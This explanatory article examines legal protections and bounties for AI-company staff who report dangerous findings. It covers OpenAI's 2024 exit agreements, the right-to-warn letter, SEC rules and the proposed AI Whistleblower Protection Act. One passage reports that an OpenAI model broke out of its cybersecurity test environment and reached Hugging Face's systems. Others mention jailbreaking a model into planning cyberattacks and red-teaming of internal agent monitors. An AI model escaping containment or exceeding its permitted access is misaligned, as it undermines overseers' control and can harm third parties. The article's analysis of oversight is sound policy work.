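# Whistleblower protections and bounties for AI employees who report undisclosed dangerous findings

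## What insiders know and what whistleblowing means

Whistleblower protections forbid employers to punish people for reporting wrongdoing or danger. Bounty programmes also pay people who report. Congress passed the Whistleblower Protection Act for federal employees in 1989, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, has run a bounty programme since 2012. Lawmakers took up both ideas for artificial intelligence mostly after May 2024, when news broke that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had pressed departing staff to sign away their freedom to criticise it. The workers concerned are the staff of frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) and the outside specialists who test those models.

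One reason to protect AI whistleblowers is that the only people able to recognise a model's risks will often be those who helped create it, as Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*. Governments can also learn of dangers through mandatory tests, audits or incident reports, but in mid-2025 US law required very little of this. State laws have since filled part of the gap.

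### How a developer tests for danger

A dangerous finding is a test result or incident suggesting that a model could cause serious harm, or that its safeguards do not work. Many such findings come from planned tests. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses legal requirements in California and the European Union, describes the company's procedure. It lists four kinds of harm to look for: large-scale cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over the model. It describes tiers of ability for each except manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach still exploratory. In cyber offence, a Tier 1 model gives roughly the help that public sources already give. A Tier 2 model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Tier 3 model can find unknown flaws in many hardened critical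 systems and build working attacks on them without human intervention.

Staff next run a battery of automated tests as a proxy for the real danger. A low score can help rule a danger out, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has reached the next tier, so the company also draws on experts who attack the system by hand ("red-teamers"), consultations and sometimes an outside evaluator. Someone then weighs all the evidence, a step OpenAI calls a holistic judgement. OpenAI also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because better tools or prompting may draw more out of it later. Two honest testers can therefore disagree about whether the same scores show that the model has crossed a danger threshold, which makes some complaints about suppressed tests hard to judge from outside.

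OpenAI's 2026 model Astra is an example of the procedure in which the company disclosed what it found. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber ability in the model, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official as saying that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), further tests had persuaded the company that the model did meet the threshold. Two days later it released the model with stronger protections. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that expert-led testing had by then shown Astra finding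 previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and building working attacks on them. The public learned of the first warning within a day because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

### Who sees the results

The tester sees the transcripts and raw scores, while people higher up mostly see summaries. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's older, voluntary safety policy, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

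Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out a longer chain. The company's specialists draft a Risk Report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve the report, then pass it with the criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. At least 200 employees receive the final report without redactions, and the rest of the regular-clearance staff receive a lightly redacted one. The company may cut material from the public version for legal reasons, to protect trade secrets or privacy, or because the details would help someone do harm, but it promises to mark every cut.

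Under that policy, Anthropic must commission an outside review if a report covers a very capable model and the public version omits what a reasonable safety researcher would need. The company notes that the many employees who read the full text will be able to object if they think the public version omits that much, which in effect makes potential whistleblowers part of the checking procedure. But those 200 readers are comparing two finished versions of the report. If the drafters softened a result before the full report was finished, only the few people who ran the test would know.

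Outsiders usually have to rely on a "system card", a safety report released with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has chapters on deception, resistance to misuse, and tests by two outside bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. But even a long report's evidence may not support its conclusions. The forum post *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* complained that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually failed to explain why results that often looked strong should count as signs of safety.

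Outside evaluators know more than the public but less than staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains that most have tested models through an external interface before release, and so have seen little of the company's internal systems. The first exception came in March 2026, when an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host more such visits. An evaluator on such a visit sees far more than a reader of system cards does, but needs the company's permission to be there.

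### Four ways to suppress a result

A suppressed result is a dangerous finding that a company withholds from outsiders who would act on it, or reports to them late or inaccurately. A company can keep a finding from the public without suppressing it. For example, a full transcript of a model breaking into an operating system would also show attackers how to do it, so a company that gives the transcript to a competent government agency but doesn't publish it has not suppressed the finding.

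A company can suppress a dangerous finding most completely by never running the test, or by running it too weakly to find anything. A model that scores low because the testers did not try hard looks the same on paper as a safe one. The same forum post accused the three companies of under-testing in this way, and of sharing too little for outsiders to tell how bad the problem was. Testing also requires staff, and the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its team for catastrophic risks in July 2026, though Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, records the company's reply that the team remains. An insider who wants to report a missing test has no document to hand over.

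A company can also run the test and withhold the result. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for standard reporting, would have developers state whether they tested earlier versions of a model and left those tests out, and which audiences received the results at which stage. Some gaps can arise without bad intent. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that if a company reports on its models only when it releases them, internal uses unrelated to a release may go unreported. A company can also mention a review without giving concrete findings. *EvalCards* (2025) notes that Google did this in its December 2024 blog post introducing Gemini Flash 2.0, which described a safety review by an internal committee.

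Publishing the result in milder form is harder to detect, because the company has still published something. The best-documented precedent comes from the oil industry. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recounts how ExxonMobil researchers modelled future warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy while the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative. In 1980 the American Petroleum Institute played down climate risk in a booklet, six months after an expert had warned its task force that warming could "bring world economic growth to a halt". In such cases an insider does have evidence, because the internal paper can be compared with the public statement.

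A report's tone can also be softened while every sentence in it stays true. In the first months of 2026, METR examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its information, and could redact what it had shared. METR admits in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its evaluators sometimes left out an unflattering claim when it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to their assessment, partly because their work depends on good relations with the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and it was unusually candid in publishing these terms.

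Finally, a result can come out too late to matter. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports every three to six months. If it decides that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has analysed publicly, it allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis. OpenAI went from its first public warning about Astra to general release in 27 days. At that pace, a month's delay can leave outsiders no time to object before release.

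### Whistleblowing and its near relations

A whistleblower is a person with inside access who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. The report is a protected disclosure if the law forbids the employer to punish the whistleblower for making it. Such punishment, called retaliation, includes dismissal, demotion, threats and blacklisting.

An engineer who argues in a launch meeting that the safeguards are too weak is dissenting, which is part of the job. The engineer becomes a whistleblower by taking the test results to someone with the power and duty to fix the problem, such as a regulator or a member of the company's board. People tend to move from dissent to whistleblowing gradually. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) looked at six cases in which the whistleblower's name is known and found that all six had tried internal channels before going outside. Some change at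 the company followed in every case. Six public cases are a skewed sample, because a complaint that management quietly fixed would never have become public.

Leaking means passing on confidential material without permission, typically to a journalist and often anonymously. Many leaks count as whistleblowing in everyday speech, and press coverage can sometimes prompt action when a report to an agency would not. But legal protection may depend on who receives the material. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover reports to government officials or within the company, but Bullock and Arnold think it probably would not cover reports to the media or watchdog groups.

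A public resignation may not disclose any finding. An employee who quits and says they have lost faith in the company's safety work has given a warning, but nobody outside the company can check it if a non-disclosure agreement (a contract not to reveal confidential information) bars the employee from including the test results.

Charnock and colleagues list interviews, meetings and access to messaging channels among the ways an embedded evaluator could gather information. Employees who answer the evaluator's questions on the company's instructions are not whistleblowing, because their employer has agreed to it. An employee becomes a whistleblower by telling the evaluator something the employer wanted withheld. Whether the evaluator can then act depends on the contract, and the options range from no escalation procedure to a report to a government body.

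Whistleblower protections aim to leave employees no worse off for speaking up, and an employer complies by not retaliating. Bounties go further and aim to leave employees better off. By mid-2025, Bullock and Arnold report, the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 people, or about $5 million each on average. A bounty is usually a share of the penalty that the authorities collect, so it depends on someone having broken the law and been penalized for it.

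### A suppressed cyber test

A hypothetical case, adapted from Bullock and Arnold, combines these ideas. A frontier developer trains a model that beats its competitors on a wide range of standard tests. In a routine safety evaluation before release, a tester finds that the model, after some jailbreaking (prompting that gets around its refusals), will plan and carry out cyberattacks. The evaluators believe these attacks would cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure to keep up with its rivals, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to circumvent and releases the model. It describes the test misleadingly in public, but the tester has the real results.

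The severe harms OpenAI plans for include single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Damage of tens of millions of dollars is far below that, so whether the finding counts as catastrophic depends on what follows when the infrastructure fails.

Three variants of the case raise different legal problems. In the lawful-release variant, no statute forbids anything the company did, including making its misleading statement, so the tester can report only a danger. This assumption is plausible, since Bullock and Arnold thought in 2025 that it was highly uncertain whether such conduct was illegal, though a prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster.

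In the broken-commitment variant, the company published a promise and then failed to keep it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, commits the company not to deploy models with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. The tester can cite such a promise, but that may help less than it seems. Bommasani and colleagues observe that releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy may not violate any existing law. The word "sufficiently" also leaves room for dispute. The company can change the text, too. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

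In the outside-tester variant, the person who finds the danger works for an independent evaluator under contract to the developer. This tester may not be a covered person, someone a given whistleblower law protects. Bommasani and colleagues call whether to include contractors a central question for AI, and warn that wider coverage makes companies spend more on reporting channels and legal arrangements. The developer can't fire the tester, but it can end the evaluator's contract or refuse it access to the next model. A law written to address dismissal may not treat either as retaliation.

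## Departure agreements, confidentiality and the 2024 right-to-warn letter

A contract can stop a tester from speaking out before retaliation becomes an issue. In the suppressed cyber test, a non-disclosure agreement would bar the tester from handing over the transcripts, and a non-disparagement agreement (a contract not to criticise a company, even on the basis of public facts) would bar them from calling the company careless. Bullock and Arnold note that both are common in the technology industry. OpenAI's version caused a scandal in 2024 because the company had tied it to pay staff had already earned.

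### What OpenAI asked departing staff to sign

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's research on controlling AI smarter than humans, resigned in mid-May 2024. Outsiders speculated about the reasons, but former employees stayed silent. Kelsey Piper (2024) explained their silence in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, an article published on 17 May by the news site Vox. OpenAI's exit agreement barred former staff from ever criticising the company or admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or later broke its terms, could lose all their vested equity.

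Equity is a share in the company's ownership, or an option to buy one. Employees earn it in stages, called vesting, and generally regard the vested portion as theirs. At a startup, equity can be worth far more than salary, and Piper thought a typical departing employee's was probably worth millions of dollars.

A second Vox report, published on 22 May and based on leaked documents, showed how OpenAI pressured departing employees to sign. A termination letter gave them 60 days to sign a "release of claims" if they wanted to keep their vested units. Such a release is ordinarily a promise not to sue, but OpenAI's came with the lifetime gag, and in return employees got only the equity they already had. In two cases the paperwork expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week to review it, and a company representative refused. Another, who wanted two more weeks, received an email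 saying that not signing "could impact your equity". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

One former employee turned down the first agreement and sought legal advice. OpenAI then sent new papers and this time threatened to bar anyone who didn't sign them from future tender offers, in which the company lets shareholders sell their shares. Because OpenAI was a private company, its staff could not sell on a stock exchange and had to wait for these offers. Anyone barred would keep their shares but be unable to sell them, and OpenAI could still truthfully say that it had not taken any back.

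OpenAI had grounds for both threats in the incorporation papers of the company that held the equity. Under those papers, departing employees who did not sign within 60 days lost their equity, and OpenAI could decide who took part in tender offers. It could also reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion".

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Most departing employees signed the departure agreement, but Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit in 2024 after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused. TIME put the equity at stake at about $2 million. Kokotajlo estimated that it was about 85 per cent of what his family owned, in replies to a forum post by simeon_c, who had suggested that funders compensate him. He expected to lose the equity, but OpenAI later said that it had never taken vested equity from anyone, including people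 who hadn't signed, so he probably kept it.

Kokotajlo's refusal left him free to criticise OpenAI, but not to reveal what he had learned there in confidence. He pointed out in the same thread that he had signed something on joining the company and still had confidentiality obligations.

### The apology and the release

OpenAI first responded to Piper's article by saying that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Piper's sources took this as a change of policy. When asked whether it was, a spokesperson said only that the statement "reflects reality". The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He said he was genuinely embarrassed by it and denied having known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from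 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

The documents in the second Vox report made these accounts harder to accept. Altman had signed the incorporation papers on 10 April 2023, and Kwon had signed a separation letter with the 60-day demand. Either man may have signed without reading every clause, but OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses could have got there without Altman's knowledge. Fortune (2025) later reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, had said in a declaration to a federal court in California that Altman lied to employees about how much he knew and how involved he was. Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor, and made the declaration in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, so his account is not neutral.

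On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed a departure agreement. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company was also releasing most of them from their non-disparagement terms and removing such terms from future exit papers. The exception was mutual provisions, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. OpenAI was vaguer about tender offers, telling Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked and that it did not expect this to change.

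That summer, Senator Brian Schatz and four other US senators wrote to OpenAI, asking it to give up any other provision it could use to penalise critics, such as the power to block sales of equity. According to NDTV, Kwon pledged in reply not to enforce non-disparagement agreements against current or former employees, with some exceptions. A spokesperson went further in Press Herald (2024), saying the company had "voided" the provisions for all current and former employees in May. Neither statement released anyone from a duty of confidentiality.

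### The right-to-warn letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after the release, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. All four who were still at OpenAI withheld their names, as did two who had left. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name. Three prominent AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

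The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about their systems' dangers but have only weak duties to tell governments about them and none to tell civil society. Employees could share this information, but confidentiality agreements barred them from raising concerns with anyone except the company that might be ignoring the problem. The signatories wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections did not solve this because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks are not yet regulated. The tester in the lawful-release variant of the cyber test would be in this position.

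The letter's signatories asked AI companies to accept four principles. A company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity. It would set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. It would support a culture of open criticism, in which staff could also take their concerns to the public as long as they protected trade secrets. It would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. The signatories agreed that employees should use the anonymous process first once one existed, but wanted them to remain free to go straight to the public until then.

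### Objections to the letter

The letter named no specific danger that any company had hidden. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo made just one concrete complaint in the accompanying press coverage. He said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that the signatories' contracts may have forbidden them to say more. That may well be true, but it makes the letter very hard to assess, because an employee with a serious finding and a strict contract would have signed the same text as an employee with only a general worry.

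More specific allegations followed in July. A letter from Senator Chuck Grassley to Altman (Grassley, 2024) cites a Washington Post report in which several employees said OpenAI had compressed its safety testing of the model GPT-4o to meet a May launch date. Investigators could check this claim against schedules and test records.

Lawmakers can exclude vague warnings by protecting only reports of serious, concrete danger. Bullock and Arnold expect the proposed federal act to do this, for better or worse, leaving fears of highly speculative future harms unprotected. The letter's gravest concern was that humans might lose control of autonomous systems and die out as a result. An employee who reported that fear without a test result to support it might get no protection under such a law.

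Companies also have real secrets to protect. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from LawAI, the legal research group that also published Bullock and Arnold's piece, warns against protecting every disclosure about frontier models. A competitor could then hire one well-placed employee and obtain a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) or the methods behind it, which would give developers less reason to invest in research. The letter partly addresses this by accepting limits for trade secrets and other intellectual property. A statute can go further and protect only confidential reports to the government.

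Public disclosure can also help attackers, as publishing a transcript of the cyber test would. The signatories conceded that staff should not release confidential information unnecessarily, but in practice their fourth principle relies on the employee to decide that the other processes have failed. In many cases the tester could reduce the harm by telling the public that the safeguards are weak and giving the transcripts only to an agency able to verify them.

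### Why an unenforceable clause still deters

American courts generally let competent adults sign away whatever rights they choose. According to LawAI, the main exception is a contract that would violate an important public policy, and courts have sometimes refused for this reason to enforce non-disclosure agreements against genuine whistleblowers. Judges use a similar idea to stop employers from firing people for reasons that violate public policy, and this often protects whistleblowing that improves public safety or helps enforce the law. But the rules vary by state and depend heavily on the facts, so whistleblowers often cannot predict how a case will go, even with a lawyer's help.

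A departing employee has to decide whether to speak out before any court rules on the gag clause. Suppose the employee has $2 million in equity and believes a court would uphold the clause only one time in ten. Speaking out would still have an expected cost of $200,000, plus legal fees, and would bring in no money. OpenAI's seven-day deadline made the decision harder because it left little time to find a lawyer who could say whether the threat to the equity was real.

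A clause that signers must keep secret adds to the effect, because outsiders can't tell how far the agreement reaches. One commenter in the forum thread with Kokotajlo had met many people who seemed constrained by agreements they had signed. They weren't comfortable working out what the contract allowed, so they shared almost nothing about the organisation. Another commenter, who had signed several of OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements for short-term work and visits, thought ordinary ones entirely reasonable and objected mainly to non-disparagement terms. Both accounts are anecdotal, and both concern contracts that had never gone before a judge.

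This can happen without a company intending it. LawAI suggests that some employers adopt very broad agreements just to be safe, and that hardly anyone filling in hiring paperwork seriously considers turning down the job.

### Rule 21F-17 and the complaint about OpenAI

Securities law deals with such clauses more directly. SEC Rule 21F-17 (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*) forbids anyone to take "any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible violation. Enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement against such a report breaks the rule. The rule makes an exception for certain information covered by lawyer-client confidentiality.

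Whistleblowers used this rule against OpenAI in 2024. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes a letter of 1 July to the SEC's chair, sent on behalf of "one or more" anonymous people who had already filed a formal complaint. According to Whistleblower Network News, their central allegation was that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses did not exempt disclosures to the SEC. They also alleged that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and had to waive any reward for reporting.

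In his letter to Altman of 1 August, Grassley asked how many times since 2023 employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. He also asked for the revised agreements and a list of any SEC investigations of OpenAI. The company's spokesperson responded, in the Press Herald report, that its whistleblower policy protected the right to raise issues with any national, state or local government agency.

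The SEC found that the shoe retailer Foot Locker broke the rule with separation agreements that required departing employees to give up any SEC whistleblower award in exchange for severance pay. SEC's *In re Foot Locker* (2026) acknowledges that the agency knew of no instance in which the company had enforced the clause or in which anyone had stayed silent because of it. The agency found a violation because the clause itself impeded reporting. Foot Locker had dropped the clause before SEC staff contacted it, according to Troutman's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026), and it settled without admitting or denying the findings. On this reasoning, OpenAI's statements that it never took anyone's equity and has since changed its paperwork would not be a complete defence.

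Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) explains that the penalty was $148,000, or $1,000 for each of the 148 agreements. A fine of that size would be negligible for a company that Vox valued at some $80 billion in 2024. The SEC has imposed much larger fines, including $18 million on J.P. Morgan Securities in January 2024.

Debevoise also calls the Foot Locker case the first settlement of its kind since January 2025, so the complaint about OpenAI led to no such settlement in between. It may still have led to an investigation, which the SEC does not normally announce. The agency has become less active in general. Hodgkins, Abecassis and Haller (2026), in *SEC's Enforcement Slowdown May Raise Oversight Questions*, counted 67 enforcement actions in the six months to March 2026, against 201 stand-alone actions in the same period a year earlier.

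Even strict enforcement by the SEC could help AI safety only to a limited extent, because the rule protects communication about possible securities violations. If the company in the cyber case had misled its investors about the test, the rule would cover the tester's report of that to the SEC. It does not cover a report to another agency that the model is dangerous.

### Immunity for trade secrets

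An employee who hands over test results may also face a claim that the results were a trade secret, meaning information that is valuable because the company keeps it secret. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, in a provision in Title 18 of the U.S. Code, gives immunity from criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade secret law for certain disclosures. It covers disclosures made in confidence to a government official or a lawyer "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law", as well as those filed under seal in a lawsuit. The act counts contractors and consultants as employees when it sets out employers' duties, which helps outside testers.

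In 2018, a federal court in Pennsylvania became the first to grant the immunity, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. A dismissed manager had sued her former employer for discrimination, and the employer responded by accusing her of keeping trade secrets and disclosing them to her lawyer. The court held that the immunity covered the disclosure.

The most important limit for AI is the phrase "violation of law". Because of it, the immunity doesn't apply in the lawful-release variant, even if the employee reports in confidence to the right agency. Criminal prosecution would still be unlikely, because theft of trade secrets under the same title requires intent to economically benefit someone other than the owner. A civil suit is a more realistic threat. The immunity also covers only trade secret law, and its text does not mention suits for breach of contract, so an employer might still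 sue over the non-disclosure agreement. The employee would again have to hope that a court found the contract contrary to public policy.

### Void waivers and banned waivers

A law against gag clauses can void them, so that no court will enforce them, or forbid employers to ask for them at all. The anti-waiver clause of the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would void such terms, while Rule 21F-17, as the SEC applied it to Foot Locker, forbids employers to use them.

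The difference between voiding a waiver and banning it matters most to an employee who doesn't know the law. If a waiver is only void, a company can leave it in the contract at little risk and let the employee assume it is binding. A departing employee with seven days to sign and no lawyer might sign and stay silent for years, although the clause would fail in court. A ban lets a regulator act on the wording alone, without waiting for an employee to break the agreement and defend a lawsuit. But an agency with falling case numbers may not enforce the ban, whereas an employee sued under a void clause can argue in court that it is void whether or not a regulator acts.

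The Defend Trade Secrets Act also requires employers to mention the immunity in any contract with an employee that governs confidential information, or to refer there to a policy document that explains how to report suspected violations. An employer that does neither cannot recover its legal fees or exemplary damages (extra sums meant to punish) if it later sues that employee under the act. This sanction is mild because it has no effect on a company that never sues. A similar notice about safety reports could still help, because employees would see it when they were working out what rights they had signed away.

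### The terms after 2024

OpenAI changed its terms voluntarily, but LawAI points out that the law that let it propose the old ones has not changed. In most places, any other developer could still ask for a similar agreement.

Employees who resign lose any equity that has not yet vested, whatever they sign or say afterwards, so banning gag clauses would not remove this financial cost of leaving. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September 2026 that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned over the dangers of AI after four months. Anthropic's equity starts to vest after six months, so Coxon left with none of it and told Axios that there was now nothing to gain from talking up the company's value. Coxon still held equity in OpenAI, a previous employer. The resignation post drew more than 115 million views, but it was a general warning, not a report of a suppressed result, and Coxon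 had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors.

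## Reporting a danger that breaks no law: the proposed federal act

Even if a gag clause is void, an employer can fire an employee for ignoring it unless a law forbids retaliation. In the United States, which anti-retaliation laws apply depends on the industry and on what the employee reports.

### The federal patchwork

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Congress has instead passed separate protections for particular industries and kinds of misconduct, often after a disaster. The collapse of Enron led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud on shareholders, and the 2008 financial crisis led to the Dodd-Frank Act (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Smulison points out in *The Future of AI Regulation* that workers in nuclear energy and aviation have clear statutory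 protections that AI workers lack. Bullock and Arnold add that railroad workers can report "hazardous safety or security conditions" without naming a broken law.

Federal employees have a similar right under the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even if no one has broken the law. A government scientist who ran the suppressed cyber test could therefore report the result and be protected. A company employee who ran the same test could not count on protection from any federal law, and most state laws also cover only reports of illegal conduct.

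Bullock and Arnold use the file-sharing service Napster to show how long the law can take to catch up with a technology. When Napster started in 1999, its legality was uncertain. By the time courts had decided, new sites were using slightly different methods, which lower courts at first ruled lawful. The Supreme Court did not reverse them until 2005. Frontier developers replace their models far faster than that, so a tester who waited for a court to settle what the law forbids would be reporting on a model no longer in use.

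### Who could report what, and to whom

On 15 May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the US Congress with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. The bill has no size threshold, and its definition of artificial intelligence covers most machine learning but excludes common products with embedded AI, such as word processors. A hospital that punished a nurse for reporting a dangerous diagnostic model could therefore break this law, just as a frontier developer could.

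A covered person could report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a failure "to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI poses to national security, public health or public safety. They could also report a security vulnerability, meaning a lapse that might let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology.

The theft provision is the easiest to satisfy. An employee can report that a model's weights are stored on a poorly guarded server simply because the lapse "could potentially" let someone take them. To report that the same model will attack a power grid, the employee must also have grounds to think that the company has responded badly.

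In all these cases a reasonable belief is enough, so an employee who turns out to be wrong can still be protected. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes the requirement as good faith. The bill's wording is somewhat stricter, because someone can sincerely hold an unreasonable belief.

The report could go to the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, it could go to a supervisor or to anyone working there who the employee reasonably believes has authority to investigate or fix the problem. Independent evaluators are not on the list, so an employee who told a visiting METR evaluator something the company wanted withheld would not be protected. It is unclear whether outside directors qualify, since a company could argue that they don't work for it. The bill doesn't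 require anyone who receives a report to investigate it.

### How serious a danger must be

The words "substantial and specific danger" come from the Whistleblower Protection Act, so courts have had decades to interpret them. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court said that judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it may come and how bad it would be. A danger that could cause harm only under speculative or improbable conditions doesn't qualify, but Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required an imminent catastrophe. The standard is therefore easier to meet than the one in California's SB 53, which generally requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

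The finding in the cyber test would probably meet the federal standard. The tester has results showing that the model will plan and carry out attacks, the company has already released it, and the evaluators expect tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company's best reply is that harm is unlikely, because someone would first have to jailbreak the model and then choose to attack. That reply is weaker if jailbreaking takes an afternoon than if it takes a team of specialists several months, so a careful tester would record how much effort it took.

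In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sayidali and colleagues pose a harder case by imagining an employee who had seen the risk beforehand and told the government. The model escaped through a vulnerability nobody had known about, so this employee could have said that the environment might fail, but not how. An employer could plausibly have called that warning speculative until the model got out.

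### "Failure to appropriately respond"

Federal employees can report a danger without saying how their agency has handled it. The AI bill would protect a report of danger only if the employee reasonably believes that someone has failed to respond appropriately.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want Congress to delete this condition. They wrote their analysis for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a think tank. Three of the four also wrote the article by Sayidali and colleagues, so the two pieces are not independent. They argue that the condition makes the employee establish both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and that no comparable law requires proof of an inadequate response. The bill doesn't define an appropriate response, and they expect courts to need years to do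 so. Meanwhile, an employer could cite even a cosmetic response to argue that the whistleblower had no protection.

The double burden is lighter than this suggests, because the reasonable-belief standard also applies to the company's response. The tester in the cyber case would not have to prove that the new safeguards were inadequate, only that they reasonably believed so. It would help a great deal that other staff also thought the safeguards easy to circumvent. The employer's ready-made defence is more troubling. Because the company did add safeguards, the dispute would be about how good they were, and the officials or jurors deciding it might never have seen a jailbreak.

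The condition also causes a timing problem. Suppose the tester finds the danger in the morning, emails a supervisor at noon and is fired that evening. At noon the company had not yet failed to respond, so on a literal reading the tester had reported a danger but not an "AI violation", the bill's term for what it covers, and had no protection. A court might count the dismissal itself as a failure to respond, but the dismissal came after the report. Deleting the condition would solve this.

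There is still a case for keeping the condition. Frontier developers test for dangers and regularly find them, and finding one isn't misconduct. When OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber ability in Astra, it told the public within a day and later strengthened the model's protections. Without the condition, an employee could have taken confidential details of that finding to any member of Congress, and the company could not have disciplined the employee even though it was already addressing the danger. Some companies might respond to that risk by showing test results to fewer people. The condition also gives employees a reason to let the company act before they report a danger outside it.

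Congress could keep much of this benefit while burdening whistleblowers less. It could protect every internal report of a substantial and specific danger and apply the condition only to reports made outside the company. The tester who emailed a supervisor at noon would then be protected from the start. Congress could also leave the condition in place but make the employer prove that its response was adequate, since the employer has most of the evidence.

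### The cyber test under the bill

In the lawful-release variant, the bill would probably protect a tester employed by the company who reported the results to a federal agency after the release. The company's misleading public statement would strengthen the tester's case, because a company that misdescribes a danger has hardly responded to it appropriately.

The bill, however, protects only a "lawful act" of reporting. Federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers only reports of suspected violations of law, and the bill does not extend it. The company could argue that the tester broke trade secret law by handing over the transcripts and so lost the bill's protection. It is hard to predict whether a court would agree. A tester could reduce the risk by telling the agency what the transcripts contain and letting it demand them from the company.

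In the broken-commitment variant, the tester can use the company's published promise to judge whether it responded appropriately. If the company promised not to release such a model until its safeguards met a certain standard, and internal tests show that they did not, the company fell short of its own standard. The tester would still need to show a reasonable belief in the danger, because breaking a voluntary promise does not by itself violate federal law.

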